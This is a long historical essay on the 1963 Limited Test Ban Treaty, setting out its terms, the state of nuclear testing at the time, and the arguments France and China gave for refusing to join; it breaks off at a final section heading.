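# France, China and the 1963 nuclear test ban: what happens when two powers make an agreement and capable third states stay out

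## The 1963 treaty and the two powers outside it

On 5 August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited (or Partial) Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and more than a hundred other states joined it. France, which had exploded its first bomb in 1960, refused, and so did China, which was about a year away from exploding one. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, while the three governments that wrote the treaty kept their own tests underground. Writers on arms control use the term "holdouts" for states that, like France and China, are able to do what a treaty forbids and decline to join it. The treaty stayed in force, and both countries later joined wider agreements on nuclear weapons.

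### What a nuclear test is for

Designers can learn for certain whether a nuclear weapon works, and with what yield (the energy of the explosion, in kilotons or megatons of TNT), only by exploding it in a test. They can learn a good deal without one, for instance by firing the chemical explosive around an inert core and recording how evenly the core collapses, but their calculations could be badly wrong. In 1954 the American test Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, yielded 15 megatons when the planners had expected about 6, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a study for the US Congress.

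The first bombs drew all their energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium-235 or plutonium-239. Each split frees two or three neutrons, which can split further nuclei, and the reaction grows rapidly if few enough neutrons escape through the surface of the material. In most designs, chemical explosives squeeze a core of fissile material, called the pit, until it is dense enough for this to happen, a method known as implosion. The *CTBT Technical Issues Handbook* (Carrigan, Harben and colleagues), which an American weapons laboratory produced for the test-ban talks of the 1990s, puts an early implosion weapon with a yield of around 10 kilotons at roughly 10,000 pounds, a weight an aircraft could carry with difficulty.

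Two further steps made weapons lighter and far more powerful. In a boosted weapon, deuterium and tritium (heavy forms of hydrogen) sit as gas in the hollow middle of the pit and fuse as it implodes. The fusion adds little energy, but its neutrons speed up the fission so much that a smaller pit gives the same yield. In a thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, a fission stage sets off a second stage containing fusion fuel. Yields rose from 10 or 20 kilotons to between a hundred kilotons and several megatons, in weapons light and small enough for an intercontinental missile to carry.

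Governments also test to check that a weapon will give no significant nuclear yield if, for example, a stray bullet sets off its explosive at one point, and to study what blast and radiation do to ships, satellites and other warheads. But the progression from fission to boosted to thermonuclear weapons matters most here. Each step took tests, so a ban restricts a state with only fission weapons more than one that already has thermonuclear weapons.

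### In the air and under the ground

An atmospheric test is the simpler kind. The original parties (the treaty's name for the three states that wrote it) set off devices on towers and barges, hung them from balloons and dropped them from aircraft. Such tests expose everyone else to fallout, the radioactive debris that returns to the ground. A burst at the surface draws up soil, and fission products condense on it. The heavier grains drop near the site and the lighter ones travel hundreds of kilometres. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation assumes that half of the volatile products of a surface test, such as strontium-90 and caesium-137, come down locally and regionally.

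A burst high enough in the air leaves no such local share. All its debris disperses through the atmosphere, so people near the test site receive less of it and the rest of the world receives more. The committee puts the threshold at a height of $55 \times Y^{0.4}$ metres, where $Y$ is the yield in kilotons. This is 55 metres for one kiloton and about 870 metres for one megaton.

An underground test takes place in a shaft or tunnel deep enough for the rock to contain the debris. In September 1957, the United States showed that this could work with a 1.7-kiloton test called Rainier, which released no radioactivity into the atmosphere and still gave its designers their measurements. *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the congressional study, explains why the gas stays underground. The shock wave pushes the surrounding rock outward, and the rock then rebounds and locks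 into a shell under more pressure than the gas inside. By the 1980s, American crews were burying their devices at about $400 \times Y^{1/3}$ feet, where $Y$ is the yield in kilotons, with a minimum of 600 feet. A 150-kiloton test was therefore about 2,100 feet down.

The National Security Archive (2003), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, calls underground testing "a more expensive procedure", and the practical details bear that out. In the American programme of the 1980s one drill hole took six to eight weeks. A tunnel could take a year of mining in three shifts a day. The device and its instruments might weigh 100 tons together. Cables carried the readings to the surface, and afterwards a crew drilled back into the solidified melt for samples. (Testing on remote Pacific atolls was not cheap either; expense was one reason why the United States opened its Nevada site.)

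Underground tests gave the United States good enough data to go on developing new weapons for decades. Very large weapons were harder to test this way. The biggest American underground test, in 1971, had a reported yield of under five megatons, which was too much for Nevada, so the government held it on an island in Alaska. The Soviet Union had exploded a 50-megaton bomb in the air ten years earlier.

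Testing underground greatly reduced fallout once crews had learned to contain the explosions. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a one-kiloton explosion above ground releases about 10 million curies of radioactivity, while all American underground tests from 1971 through 1988 combined released about 54,000. Leaks were much larger around the time of the treaty. One underground test in 1962, Des Moines, released 11 million curies, about as much as a one-kiloton explosion above ground.

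Atmospheric tests are also easier for outsiders to detect than underground ones. The fireball gives off a characteristic double flash, and the wind carries its debris to collectors thousands of kilometres away. A small underground explosion may produce little that a distant observer can detect except seismic waves, which are hard to tell from those of a small earthquake.

### From the Cuban crisis to Moscow

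The treaty banned only some tests because the three powers could not agree on inspections. They had negotiated over a complete ban since 1958, at first under a moratorium on testing that each had declared for itself and could end. The Soviet Union ended it in September 1961. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors on Soviet soil, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as spying. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 left both John F. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanting an agreement. In December Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year, believing that an American negotiator had already accepted such a number, but the negotiator maintained that he had said eight to ten. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a US State Department account of the talks, traces this dispute into the spring. *Limited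 Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003) recounts that on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced he would accept a ban on tests in the air, in space and under water, which needed no inspections. When the final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, he ruled out even a single inspection, so the negotiators gave up on a complete ban and initialled the partial one on 25 July.

Britain took a full part in writing the treaty. The draft discussed in Moscow was Anglo-American, and Lord Hailsham negotiated there for Britain alongside the American envoy, Averell Harriman. Most accounts nonetheless describe a bargain between two powers. The JFK Library writes that "the two nations agreed" on 25 July, and *Milestones in U.S.-Russian Arms Control* (U.S. Mission Geneva, 2012) lists the treaty as a U.S.-Russian milestone. This simplification is fair because the dispute over inspections, which had blocked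 a ban for nearly five years, was above all between Washington and Moscow. Britain could encourage them to compromise but could not settle the dispute itself. It was also a much smaller tester, and it later carried out its underground tests in Nevada, hosted by the United States.

### The terms

The treaty has a preamble and five short articles, which the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space and under Water* (1964) reproduces in full. In the preamble, the original parties commit themselves to seek an end to all test explosions "for all time" and state their wish to stop radioactive contamination of the environment.

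Under Article I, each party promises not to conduct or permit a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in space or under water at any place under its control. The ban covers weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", which includes explosions for civil purposes such as digging canals. Underground tests are allowed if they spread no radioactive debris outside the territory of the state that conducts them. The article's second paragraph forbids parties to cause, encourage or take part in a banned explosion anywhere. A party that lent France a Pacific island for an atmospheric test, or helped China prepare one, would break the treaty.

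Under Article II any party may propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can call a conference to consider it. An amendment needs a majority that includes all three original parties to pass, so each of them has a veto. France or China could have joined, but like any other later party, each would have had a vote and no veto.

Article III opens the treaty to every state, and those that did not sign before it took effect may join at any time by accession. The treaty could take effect once its three original parties had ratified it, giving the formal consent that makes a signature binding. France and China therefore could not delay it by staying out. The US Senate gave its consent by 80 votes to 19 in September, and the treaty took effect on 10 October 1963. Forty years later, Kimball and Boese counted 124 parties.

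Article IV gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a party withdraw, on three months' notice to all the others, if it judges that "extraordinary events" connected with nuclear testing have put its supreme interests at risk. The Anglo-American draft had allowed withdrawal if some country carried out a nuclear test that others considered a threat to their security. According to the Office of the Historian, the Soviet side accepted a withdrawal clause only when the Americans gave up an exception for peaceful explosions. The final wording is broader and names no country, but a French or Chinese test could clearly be grounds for withdrawal. The United States also prepared for the treaty to collapse. In the late 1980s it was still maintaining a site at Johnston Atoll, in the Pacific, for a return to atmospheric testing.

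Article V makes the English and Russian texts equally authentic. The treaty does not provide for inspection or set a penalty for a breach. It also does not prohibit the use of nuclear weapons in war, and the American negotiators had to reassure the Joint Chiefs of Staff on this point.

### Where the five programmes stood in August 1963

The three original parties had all developed high-yield weapons before they signed the treaty. The United States had tested since 1945 and exploded its first thermonuclear device in 1952. The Soviet Union first tested on 29 August 1949 and exploded a thermonuclear device in 1953; Norris and Cochran count 715 Soviet tests by 1990. Britain carried out 21 atmospheric tests between 1952 and 1958, including shots in the megaton range in its Pacific series of 1957 and 1958. The pace was fastest just before the treaty, when the United States and the Soviet Union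 tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, by the National Security Archive's count. The original parties carried out well over 400 of the 543 atmospheric tests that the UN committee lists for all countries from 1945 to 1980, and they carried out all of theirs before signing.

France had exploded four low-yield devices at the surface near Reggane, in the Algerian Sahara, in 1960 and 1961. It had then moved its testing underground at In Ecker, also in Algeria, where it conducted 13 tests in all before it left. So France already knew how to test underground, which the treaty allowed. But it had not yet developed thermonuclear weapons, only fission ones, and its government wanted to complete its own nuclear force.

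China did not test a nuclear weapon until October 1964, fourteen months after the treaty was signed. U.S. Mission Geneva counts it among five nuclear powers at the time of the treaty, which is a year too early. Mao Zedong and his colleagues had committed to a weapons programme in the mid-1950s, soon after a confrontation with the United States over Taiwan, and by 1963 they regarded Soviet participation in the Moscow talks as a move against them.

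Both states later entered nuclear arms control through two treaties. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including France and China, and bars all other parties from having nuclear weapons. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, including those underground. Most states have signed it, but it is not in force.

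| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 1963 | The original parties sign the 1963 treaty; France and China refuse to join |
| October 1964 | China's first nuclear test |
| 1966 | France begins atmospheric tests in the Pacific |
| 1974 | Last French atmospheric test |
| 1980 | Last Chinese atmospheric test |
| 1992 | France and China accede to the NPT |
| 1996 | France and China sign the CTBT |

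## France's case for refusing

Charles de Gaulle, the French president, announced France's refusal at a press conference in Paris on 29 July 1963, four days after the negotiators in Moscow had initialled the text. He was content for the three powers to stop some of their tests, but said the agreement "ne changeait rien à la terrible menace" (did nothing to change the terrible threat) that the two rivals' nuclear weapons posed to the world. According to Time magazine's *Cold War*, he added that the agreement "cannot inconvenience anybody, and in any case, not us". He said France would go on acquiring the means of destruction that the other powers had, because without them it would no longer control its own security and independence. He was unimpressed by the long list of signatories, since most had no means of testing. Time's *France* reports that he compared their promise to "asking someone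 not to swim across the Channel".

### The circular of 7 October

The fullest version of the argument is the French Foreign Ministry's *Dépêche circulaire du Quai d'Orsay sur les expériences atomiques françaises* (1963). The ministry sent it to every French embassy because it expected criticism at the United Nations that autumn, so it is a brief for diplomats to argue from and not a record of how the government made up its mind. Its case against the treaty has four steps:

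1. The treaty provides for "ni destruction, ni limitation, ni contrôle" (no destruction, limitation or inspection) of any category of weapon, so it is not disarmament.
2. It allows underground tests, which the nuclear powers can use to improve the weapons they have. They may also keep their stocks and add to them.
3. Its most obvious effect is therefore to "cristalliser à leur niveau actuel" the American and Soviet arsenals, that is, to fix them at their present level. The Americans admitted to having tens of thousands of warheads.
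4. The Russians and Americans have tested so much that they can stop testing in the atmosphere without danger to themselves. France has not, and its government has a duty to obtain the modern weapons that other countries possess.

Maurice Couve de Murville, the foreign minister, made the last point more sharply in a debate on 29 October, recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral* (1963). He told the deputies that joining was "un geste purement platonique", a gesture with no practical effect, for everyone else, because the three powers had more weapons than any foreseeable war could require and most other countries had never meant to test. He argued that France would have been "le seul des pays adhérents pour lequel l'adhésion aurait eu des conséquences", the only member for which joining would have had consequences.

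This is a strong argument, since France was halfway through a programme that the others had finished. In a 1964 debate at the Assemblée nationale, even a critic who regretted the refusal granted that the treaty favoured the two leading nuclear powers. But Couve de Murville overstated the contrast, because the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their easiest way of testing very large weapons. This was a real loss, though much smaller than the one France would have taken on by signing.

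The first step of the argument is true, and the treaty's negotiators agreed that it was not a disarmament agreement. It is less clear why that was a reason to stay out. François Billoux, a Communist deputy, conceded in the October debate that the treaty did not end the arms race, but he valued it as a first obstacle to the most dangerous tests and to the spread of nuclear weapons. The preamble gave a second purpose, stopping radioactive contamination. The ministry left that purpose out of its account of the treaty and discussed fallout only when defending French tests.

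The second and third steps are inconsistent as written. If the leading powers could improve and enlarge their arsenals, the treaty did not freeze those arsenals. It might have frozen the ranking, with France below the others, but only if France could not catch up by testing underground.

French officials were already using this reasoning two years before the treaty. In July 1961, Couve de Murville (1961) told the embassy in Washington that France could not consider a halt to tests without decisive steps to convert existing stocks to peaceful use. In a note of 21 March 1963, more than four months before the treaty, the French Foreign Ministry (1963) again denied that ending tests was disarmament.

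### The weapons France still lacked

France's refusal rested on a theory of deterrence. Pierre Gallois, a retired French air force general, doubted that any country could protect another from nuclear blackmail, because doing so would risk its own destruction. A leading state therefore needed its own nuclear weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine described this as the official French position. The programme predated de Gaulle's presidency. According to ICAAD's *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*, a French account in an online archive, Prime Minister Félix Gaillard decided in early 1958 to build a plutonium bomb and test it in 1960. The United States helped Britain with its nuclear weapons but had not helped France, although in *Letter From President Kennedy to President de Gaulle*, Kennedy had asked de Gaulle to keep his position open while they explored a new understanding.

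The first French nuclear force, the *force de frappe*, was to consist of Mirage IV bombers carrying fission bombs. Nine days before the press conference, Maurice Faure, leader of the Radical Party, wrote in *Le Monde* that he expected little of it. In *Strike capability and our potential*, Faure (1963) assumed about 40 aircraft from 1965, with bombs of less than 50 kilotons, and thought that a dozen at most would take off in time. They would depend on NATO to warn of an attack and on tankers bought from the United States to refuel in flight. They would have to cross Soviet defences that included more than 60 missile ramps on the western side of Moscow alone. In an October 1963 article kept by the Institut Tribune Socialiste (1963), a left-wing critic predicted that by 1970 the force would be less than a hundredth the size of the existing American one.

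These criticisms can also support the case for testing. If the bombers were as weak as Faure thought, a French deterrent would depend on the weapons that came after them, above all missile submarines, the first of which the government planned to launch in 1970. Submarine missiles needed compact, powerful warheads. France had not developed any, and it had yet to build the plant to make tritium for them. Faure concluded instead that France would always be a generation behind and should work for a European force rather than a French one. The government replied, in effect, that it did not need to match anyone. It wanted what speakers in the 1964 debate called "dissuasion proportionnelle", a force just large enough to make attacking France not worthwhile. But one of those speakers pointed out that hydrogen bombs already outclassed the 60-kiloton bombs France was making.

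Time reported at the start of 1963 that de Gaulle had told his ministers that France would have a hydrogen bomb. But Billaud and Journé, whose history of the bomb draws on Pierre Billaud's own part in the work, maintain that the political and defence authorities did not support research on it until 1966. France first tested one in 1968. Billaud may remember his superiors as slower to act than they were, but if the account is right, France in 1963 was protecting its freedom to develop a hydrogen bomb later rather than a programme that was well under way.

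### From the Sahara to Polynesia

France also needed a new test site. Both its sites, Reggane and In Ecker, were in Algeria, which became independent in July 1962. On 27 July the Defence Council, which decided military policy under the president, chose to create a test range in Polynesia. According to an editors' footnote to the published circular, France could not continue its tests in the Sahara under the Évian accords, which had ended the Algerian war.

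That explanation is too simple, because France kept both sites for several more years and tested at In Ecker until 1966. The circular announced further Saharan tests and promised that they would be underground, but the army may have been planning otherwise. The Conversation's *France struggled to relinquish Algeria as a nuclear test site, archives reveal* reports that French officials probably prepared a fifth atmospheric test at Reggane for 1964. In spring 1963 General Jean Thiry, who ran the test sites, mentioned reopening the range there for an atmospheric test. Ahmed Ben Bella, Algeria's leader and a strong supporter of the treaty, repeatedly asked France to give up the site. France did not carry out the fifth test.

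French officers had considered moving the tests to Polynesia before Algeria became independent. Regnault's *La France à la recherche de sites nucléaires (1957-1963)* begins its history of the search five years before independence. A witness at a recent Assemblée nationale inquiry described a 1957 report by General Charles Ailleret that found only two suitable places in the world: the Sahara, for the time being, and the Tuamotu islands in Polynesia, which lacked an airport. Algerian independence set a deadline for the move. It also meant that the government had committed itself to a range for atmospheric tests a year before the Moscow treaty.

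### Whether underground tests would have been enough

The treaty allowed tests like those at In Ecker, the largest of which yielded 127 kilotons, according to *France's Nuclear Tests*. This was about twice the yield of the bombs for the Mirages. France could therefore have signed and still completed its first generation of weapons.

Hydrogen bombs were harder to test underground. French tests in Polynesia between 1966 and 1970 reached 2,600 kilotons. Under the rule American crews followed in the 1980s, a test of that size needs about 5,500 feet of rock above it, compared with about 2,000 feet for the largest test at In Ecker. The United States carried out a still larger underground test in 1971, but only after fourteen years of testing underground. In 1963 no country had developed its first hydrogen bomb without atmospheric tests. French designers might have worked at lower yields and relied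 more on calculation, but this would have taken longer and made the result less certain.

The treaty would have seriously hindered France's development of the hydrogen bomb, but it would not have kept France from being a nuclear power, contrary to what some of the official rhetoric implied. From 1975 France tested beneath the Polynesian atolls well over a hundred times, and through 1988 none of those tests exceeded 112 kilotons. So the atolls were suitable for underground testing, and France could maintain and improve an arsenal that way. But these tests do not show whether France could have developed a hydrogen bomb underground, because it had already tested hydrogen bombs in the air.

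### What counted as enough tests

De Gaulle had already used the argument about past tests two years earlier. In *Press conference held by Charles de Gaulle* (1961), he said that the Americans and Soviets no longer needed to test because each side could already destroy the whole world. He contrasted France's three tests with at least 120 by the others, and complained that the outcry was against France alone. Both powers resumed testing within six months.

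De Gaulle accepted American nuclear testing. In a February 1962 letter to Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, which Couve de Murville (1962) passed on to Washington, he agreed that the Western powers could not let themselves fall behind after the Soviet explosions. He evidently thought that even a power able to destroy the world had to keep improving its weapons if a rival was doing so. He also approved of Britain lending Christmas Island to the Americans for their tests.

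By October 1963 the Foreign Ministry had narrowed the claim to tests in the atmosphere, and this version proved correct, since none of the three powers returned to atmospheric testing. The ministry promised that France would limit the number of its own tests, but it did not give the number or name a weapon after which France would be ready to sign. Couve de Murville said only that the programme was far from complete. Other governments therefore could not tell whether France wanted time to catch up or would refuse any ban at all.

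### The offer to scrap delivery vehicles

France had a counter-proposal. In October 1959 Jules Moch, its delegate at the United Nations, suggested that the powers begin by eliminating the aircraft, missiles and ships that carry nuclear weapons. The ministry argued that stocks of warheads had grown too large for anyone to hope to find them all, but that delivery vehicles might be easier to control. At the same time, states would convert substantial quantities of fissile material to peaceful use under inspection. De Gaulle raised the idea again on 29 July 1963 and suggested a conference of the four nuclear powers. Couve de Murville told the Assembly that if real disarmament began, France would be the first to ask for the sacrifice of all atomic weapons, including its own.

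The critics in the Assembly did not object to the idea itself. André Chandernagor, a Socialist like Moch, argued that vehicles had become far harder to inspect since 1959 because they were more numerous, smaller and more widely dispersed. He also asked who would listen to France after it had refused to join either the Geneva disarmament conference or the Moscow talks. Billoux complained that no proposal had followed the press conference. France had even declined to sponsor a United Nations resolution against putting nuclear weapons in orbit, although de Gaulle had expressed interest in controls on space vehicles. Time thought de Gaulle knew that his plan had virtually no chance of succeeding.

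France would probably have accepted the terms it offered, since its officials had repeated them for four years. But the offer was a weak negotiating move because it would have required the United States and the Soviet Union to dismantle the forces on which their security rested, while France had few delivery vehicles of its own to give up. Couve de Murville also promised to present it only "when the time came" ("le moment venu").

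### Few, safe and no excuse for others

The rest of the circular defended the French tests themselves. The ministry said they were at most comparable to the series that had given Britain its weapons, which, as far as it knew, had not provoked such protests. *France's Nuclear Tests* lists 46 tests in Polynesia from 1966 to 1974, more than twice Britain's 21 in the atmosphere, so the ministry's comparison proved wrong by number of tests. The comparison with the leading nuclear powers was fairer, since all 46 tests together yielded about 10 megatons, a fifth of the yield of the largest Soviet explosion.

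The ministry argued that the Pacific tests would be safe, citing precautions, talks with other Pacific governments and the remoteness of the range. It added that France had the strongest interest in protecting people in Polynesia because 30,000 French nationals lived there. Fallout from the tests later reached inhabited Polynesian islands. The assurance that underground tests in the Sahara could not affect anyone's health was already doubtful, because in May 1962 a test at In Ecker, code-named Béryl, had leaked a radioactive cloud over the people watching it, including two French ministers.

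Finally, the ministry denied that French tests would give others a pretext to resume their own or to seek the bomb. It was right that the three powers would not use them as a pretext to resume testing. On the spread of weapons, it answered that France could not stop a determined country from building them, and that few countries had the money and skill. This did not answer the critics, who objected to the example France set. If France could ask "Pourquoi pas nous ?" (why not us?), Billoux told the Assembly, another country could ask the same tomorrow. Gallois's theory gave France little basis for a reply, because under it every leading state should have nuclear weapons. China, which was similarly charging that the treaty protected a monopoly, was already preparing its first test.

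## China's case for refusing

The Chinese government published its refusal on 31 July 1963, two days after de Gaulle's press conference and five days before the signing in Moscow. It called the treaty a "dirty fraud" and said China could not think of joining it. Much of its reasoning was close to de Gaulle's, but China was attacking its own ally, the Soviet Union, with which it had had a treaty of alliance since 1950. Beijing accused the Soviet leaders of siding with the United States against China and betraying their own people. According to the CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963), Chinese radio was still repeating the statement on 6 August.

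Moscow answered on 3 August, and the two governments exchanged long public statements until late September. Both revealed military dealings they had kept secret, but Clemens (1965) warned in *Moscow and Arms Control* that both also distorted and exaggerated.

### A ban that left the arsenals alone

The Chinese government complained that the treaty separated ending nuclear tests from abolishing nuclear weapons. Taiwan Today, a hostile outlet that quoted the statement at length, reported its claim that the treaty legalised the continued manufacture, stockpiling and use of nuclear weapons by the three powers. Wang Bingnan, the Chinese ambassador in Poland, made the same case to his American counterpart on 7 August in Warsaw, where the two governments held regular talks despite having no diplomatic relations. The State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State*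 (1963) records Wang's argument that the treaty made nuclear war more likely, because it left the United States free to test underground while restricting countries that had no protection against American weapons.

China's best evidence came from Soviet officials. In August 1962 Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet delegate in Geneva, had rejected a similar Anglo-American draft, arguing that legal underground tests would give the West a one-sided military advantage. Khrushchev had made similar remarks in 1961. The Soviet government replied on 3 August 1963 that science was moving fast and "what was unacceptable only yesterday might prove most useful today", but did not explain which scientific advance had changed its position.

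On 21 August the Soviet government gave a better answer to the charge that the treaty "legalised" American underground testing and warhead production. It said the United States had already been free to do both, and the Soviet Union kept the same freedom. This rebuts the charge, since no earlier agreement had forbidden either activity. The Chinese government then argued, on 1 September, that the Americans were ahead in underground testing. In *A Reply to Peking* (1963), published three weeks later, the Soviet government countered that the core of its strength lay in weapons that underground tests did not improve, presumably the very large ones. If so, the treaty helped the Soviet Union keep a lead, because the Americans could no longer test weapons of the largest sizes.

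### Monopoly and sovereign right

Chen Yi, China's foreign minister, told Pakistan's ambassador on 12 August that the underground testing that the treaty allowed would "establish a nuclear and political monopoly", mainly an American and Soviet one (*Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi*, 1963, Wilson Center Digital Archive). China usually described it as a monopoly of three powers. Both descriptions were wrong, because France already had the bomb. But China had more reason than France to complain of exclusion, since it had not yet tested a nuclear weapon.

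China had by then been making its argument about sovereignty for a year. On 25 August 1962 the Soviet government told Beijing that Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, had proposed an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. China protested in three memoranda, the last on 6 June 1963. *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability* (Hughes 1963), a State Department intelligence memorandum, quotes China's warning that it would not tolerate a Soviet-American treaty meant to deprive it of the right to resist American nuclear threats. *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone* (Sinha 1964), by an Indian official, quotes China's further demand that Moscow not "act for China" in promising that China would not make nuclear weapons.

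Soviet officials said they had tried more than once to persuade Beijing that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons served every socialist country, including China. On 14 July 1963, the day before the final talks opened in Moscow, the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party published an open letter against the Chinese party (CPSU Central Committee, 1963). Beijing therefore had little reason to expect Moscow to defend Chinese interests in the talks.

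China was right that the Soviet Union could not sign away Chinese rights, but the treaty bound only the states that joined it. Its only direct effect on China was to forbid those states to help with Chinese atmospheric tests. China's objection applied better to Rusk's proposal. Chinese leaders evidently expected the test ban to lead to an agreement of that kind, which it did five years later.

### The promise of a bomb

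The Soviet Union had helped China's nuclear programme a great deal. Under an agreement of April 1955, it supplied a research reactor and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), according to Shen and Xia (2012), two historians who used Chinese and Russian archives. Chinese physicists also trained at a joint institute at Dubna, outside Moscow, and China paid a fifth of its costs. When a Soviet team arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing in May 1957, about 60 nuclear physicists worked there. By the time the team's leader left in November 1959, there were about 6,000, according to a former head of the institute.

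Moscow was much slower to help with weapons. When China asked in 1956 for comprehensive assistance in building missiles, the Soviet party offered some teaching and university places for 50 students. According to Shen and Xia, the Soviet government was proposing a test ban to the United States and Britain at the time, and a Chinese bomb would damage the negotiations. But it also wanted China to support its disarmament policy, and would have to give nuclear aid in return.

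On 15 October 1957 China and the Soviet Union nevertheless signed an agreement on "new technology for national defence". Khrushchev had a strong motive to sign. Communist parties were about to meet in Moscow, and while some East European leaders wanted more independence, Mao supported Soviet leadership there. Hughes thought the Soviet leaders might have promised limited help to keep China's goodwill, expecting that the help would not bring a Chinese weapon much closer.

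In its statement of 15 August 1963, the Chinese government announced that Moscow had torn up this agreement on 20 June 1959 and refused to hand over a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. It called the refusal a gift to President Eisenhower, whom Khrushchev visited that September. The Soviet government did not deny the facts but complained that China was publishing defence secrets and distorting them.

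Clemens noticed that China did not quite say in its statement that the 1957 agreement had promised a bomb, so the Soviet refusal might have broken the spirit of the agreement but not its letter. Later archival work supports the Chinese version on this point but not on the motive. In *Between aid and restriction*, Shen and Xia argue that Khrushchev took back his promise because the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 had unnerved the Soviet leadership. The two motives are compatible, since an ally who might start a war over Taiwan was also an obstacle to better relations with Washington. In the summer of 1960 Moscow withdrew all its specialists from China, and they left, as President Johnson later put it, "with the blueprints under their arms".

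All this happened at least three years before the treaty, so China lost no aid because of the treaty. But this history explains why Chinese leaders took it as a hostile act when the Soviet Union signed alongside the United States. They said on 15 August that they had long since given up hope that the Soviet leaders would help them develop their own nuclear strength.

### The Soviet shield

Moscow's main reply was that China did not need a bomb. On 3 August it declared that the Soviet "nuclear shield" protected every socialist country, including China. According to NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs*, the Soviet government argued in its 21 August statement that making two or three bombs would exhaust the Chinese economy without solving China's problem. It added that the West would respond by aiming more weapons at China, and that Chinese leaders could safely attack the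 treaty only because Soviet power protected them. It also argued that it could not arm China and still object when the United States armed West Germany.

In September 1963 Moscow cited Mao against China's position, claiming he had said in September 1958 that China "need not organise the production of such weapons" because they were costly and the Soviet Union already had them. If he did say this, it did not reflect Chinese policy, because Chen Yi had told German journalists in May 1958 that China would make atomic bombs.

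The argument about cost was reasonable, and Hughes thought it contained "a large measure of truth". China was recovering from the Great Leap Forward, Mao's disastrous attempt at rapid industrialisation. But the Soviet leaders underestimated what China could do. In July 1963 Khrushchev privately doubted that it would explode a nuclear device within a year or two. It did so fifteen months later, and tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967. The Chinese leaders also accepted the expense, and Moscow itself reported that they were ready to work for a hundred years if necessary.

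The Soviet replies lent some support to China's argument that it could not rely on Soviet protection. Moscow said that another socialist nuclear power would add nothing to the camp's defences, provided that the camp "is regarded as a single whole". Hughes read this as an implied threat to withdraw protection from China. Beijing's complaint was that this protection depended on its obedience. Moscow had already refused to back China's riskier moves in the 1958 crisis, when China was shelling Quemoy, an island held by the rival Chinese government on Taiwan. China's reasoning resembles Gallois's, with the Soviet Union in place of the United States.

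In public, Chinese spokesmen dismissed the idea that Soviet nuclear weapons protected China. At an anti-nuclear conference in Hiroshima in early August, a Soviet delegate claimed that Moscow had offered to use atomic weapons in China's defence, and his Chinese counterpart called the claim an insult. But a week later Zhou Enlai, the premier, told the Pakistani ambassador that if the United States attacked, the alliance would take effect whatever Khrushchev personally wanted. Zhou may well have believed that the alliance still deterred an outright American attack, while doubting that it would help China in a lesser confrontation such as the one over Taiwan, though perhaps he only wanted to reassure a friendly government.

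### The offer to abolish all nuclear weapons

China had a counter-proposal, which Zhou sent to every head of government on 2 August. Peking Review (1963) printed the letter. All countries would declare that they would not use, trade, make, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. They would destroy the existing weapons and the means of delivering them, and close the laboratories and factories. Four measures would come first:

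1. Countries would dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons they kept abroad.
2. They would set up nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Asian and Pacific region, the last of which would include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
3. They would stop exporting and importing nuclear weapons and the data needed to make them.
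4. They would end all tests, including those underground.

A conference of all heads of government would discuss the plan. The proposal did not mention inspection, which had long been an obstacle to a complete test ban. The first measure would have affected the United States most, because it had bases and nuclear forces all round China. The second, a Pacific zone that included the United States and the Soviet Union, would have come close to disarming both countries. But the fourth would have stopped China's own programme before its first test.

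Moscow called the plan propaganda. According to the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, Washington thought it too "sweeping and unrealistic" to consider seriously. The Soviet government added that China had copied the plan from Soviet proposals that Beijing had recently described as "illusions". It also pointed out that by 1 September the Chinese had retreated to asking for a ban on the use of nuclear weapons.

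Sinha, writing for the Indian foreign ministry, judged the offer tactical. He thought China wanted to please Asian opinion, to give itself an excuse for building a bomb, and to keep American missiles out of Japan and South Korea until it had its own deterrent. He noted that China's earlier calls for a nuclear-free Asia had not included a promise to give up atomic weapons. Sinha was not neutral, since India had fought a border war with China in 1962. But he could quote Chen Yi, who told Japanese journalists in October 1963 that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and that China needed tests for its prestige.

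Some evidence suggests that the diplomacy was more than a show. In the confidential Warsaw talks, Wang presented a draft joint announcement and pressed for a meeting in September rather than October to hear the American answer. Under the draft, the two governments would together propose the Pacific zone, while the United States alone would withdraw its bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. Chinese leaders would probably have welcomed that bargain, but they can hardly have expected the United States to accept it. Like the French with their plan to scrap delivery vehicles, they offered nothing smaller instead.

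### Winning support against the treaty

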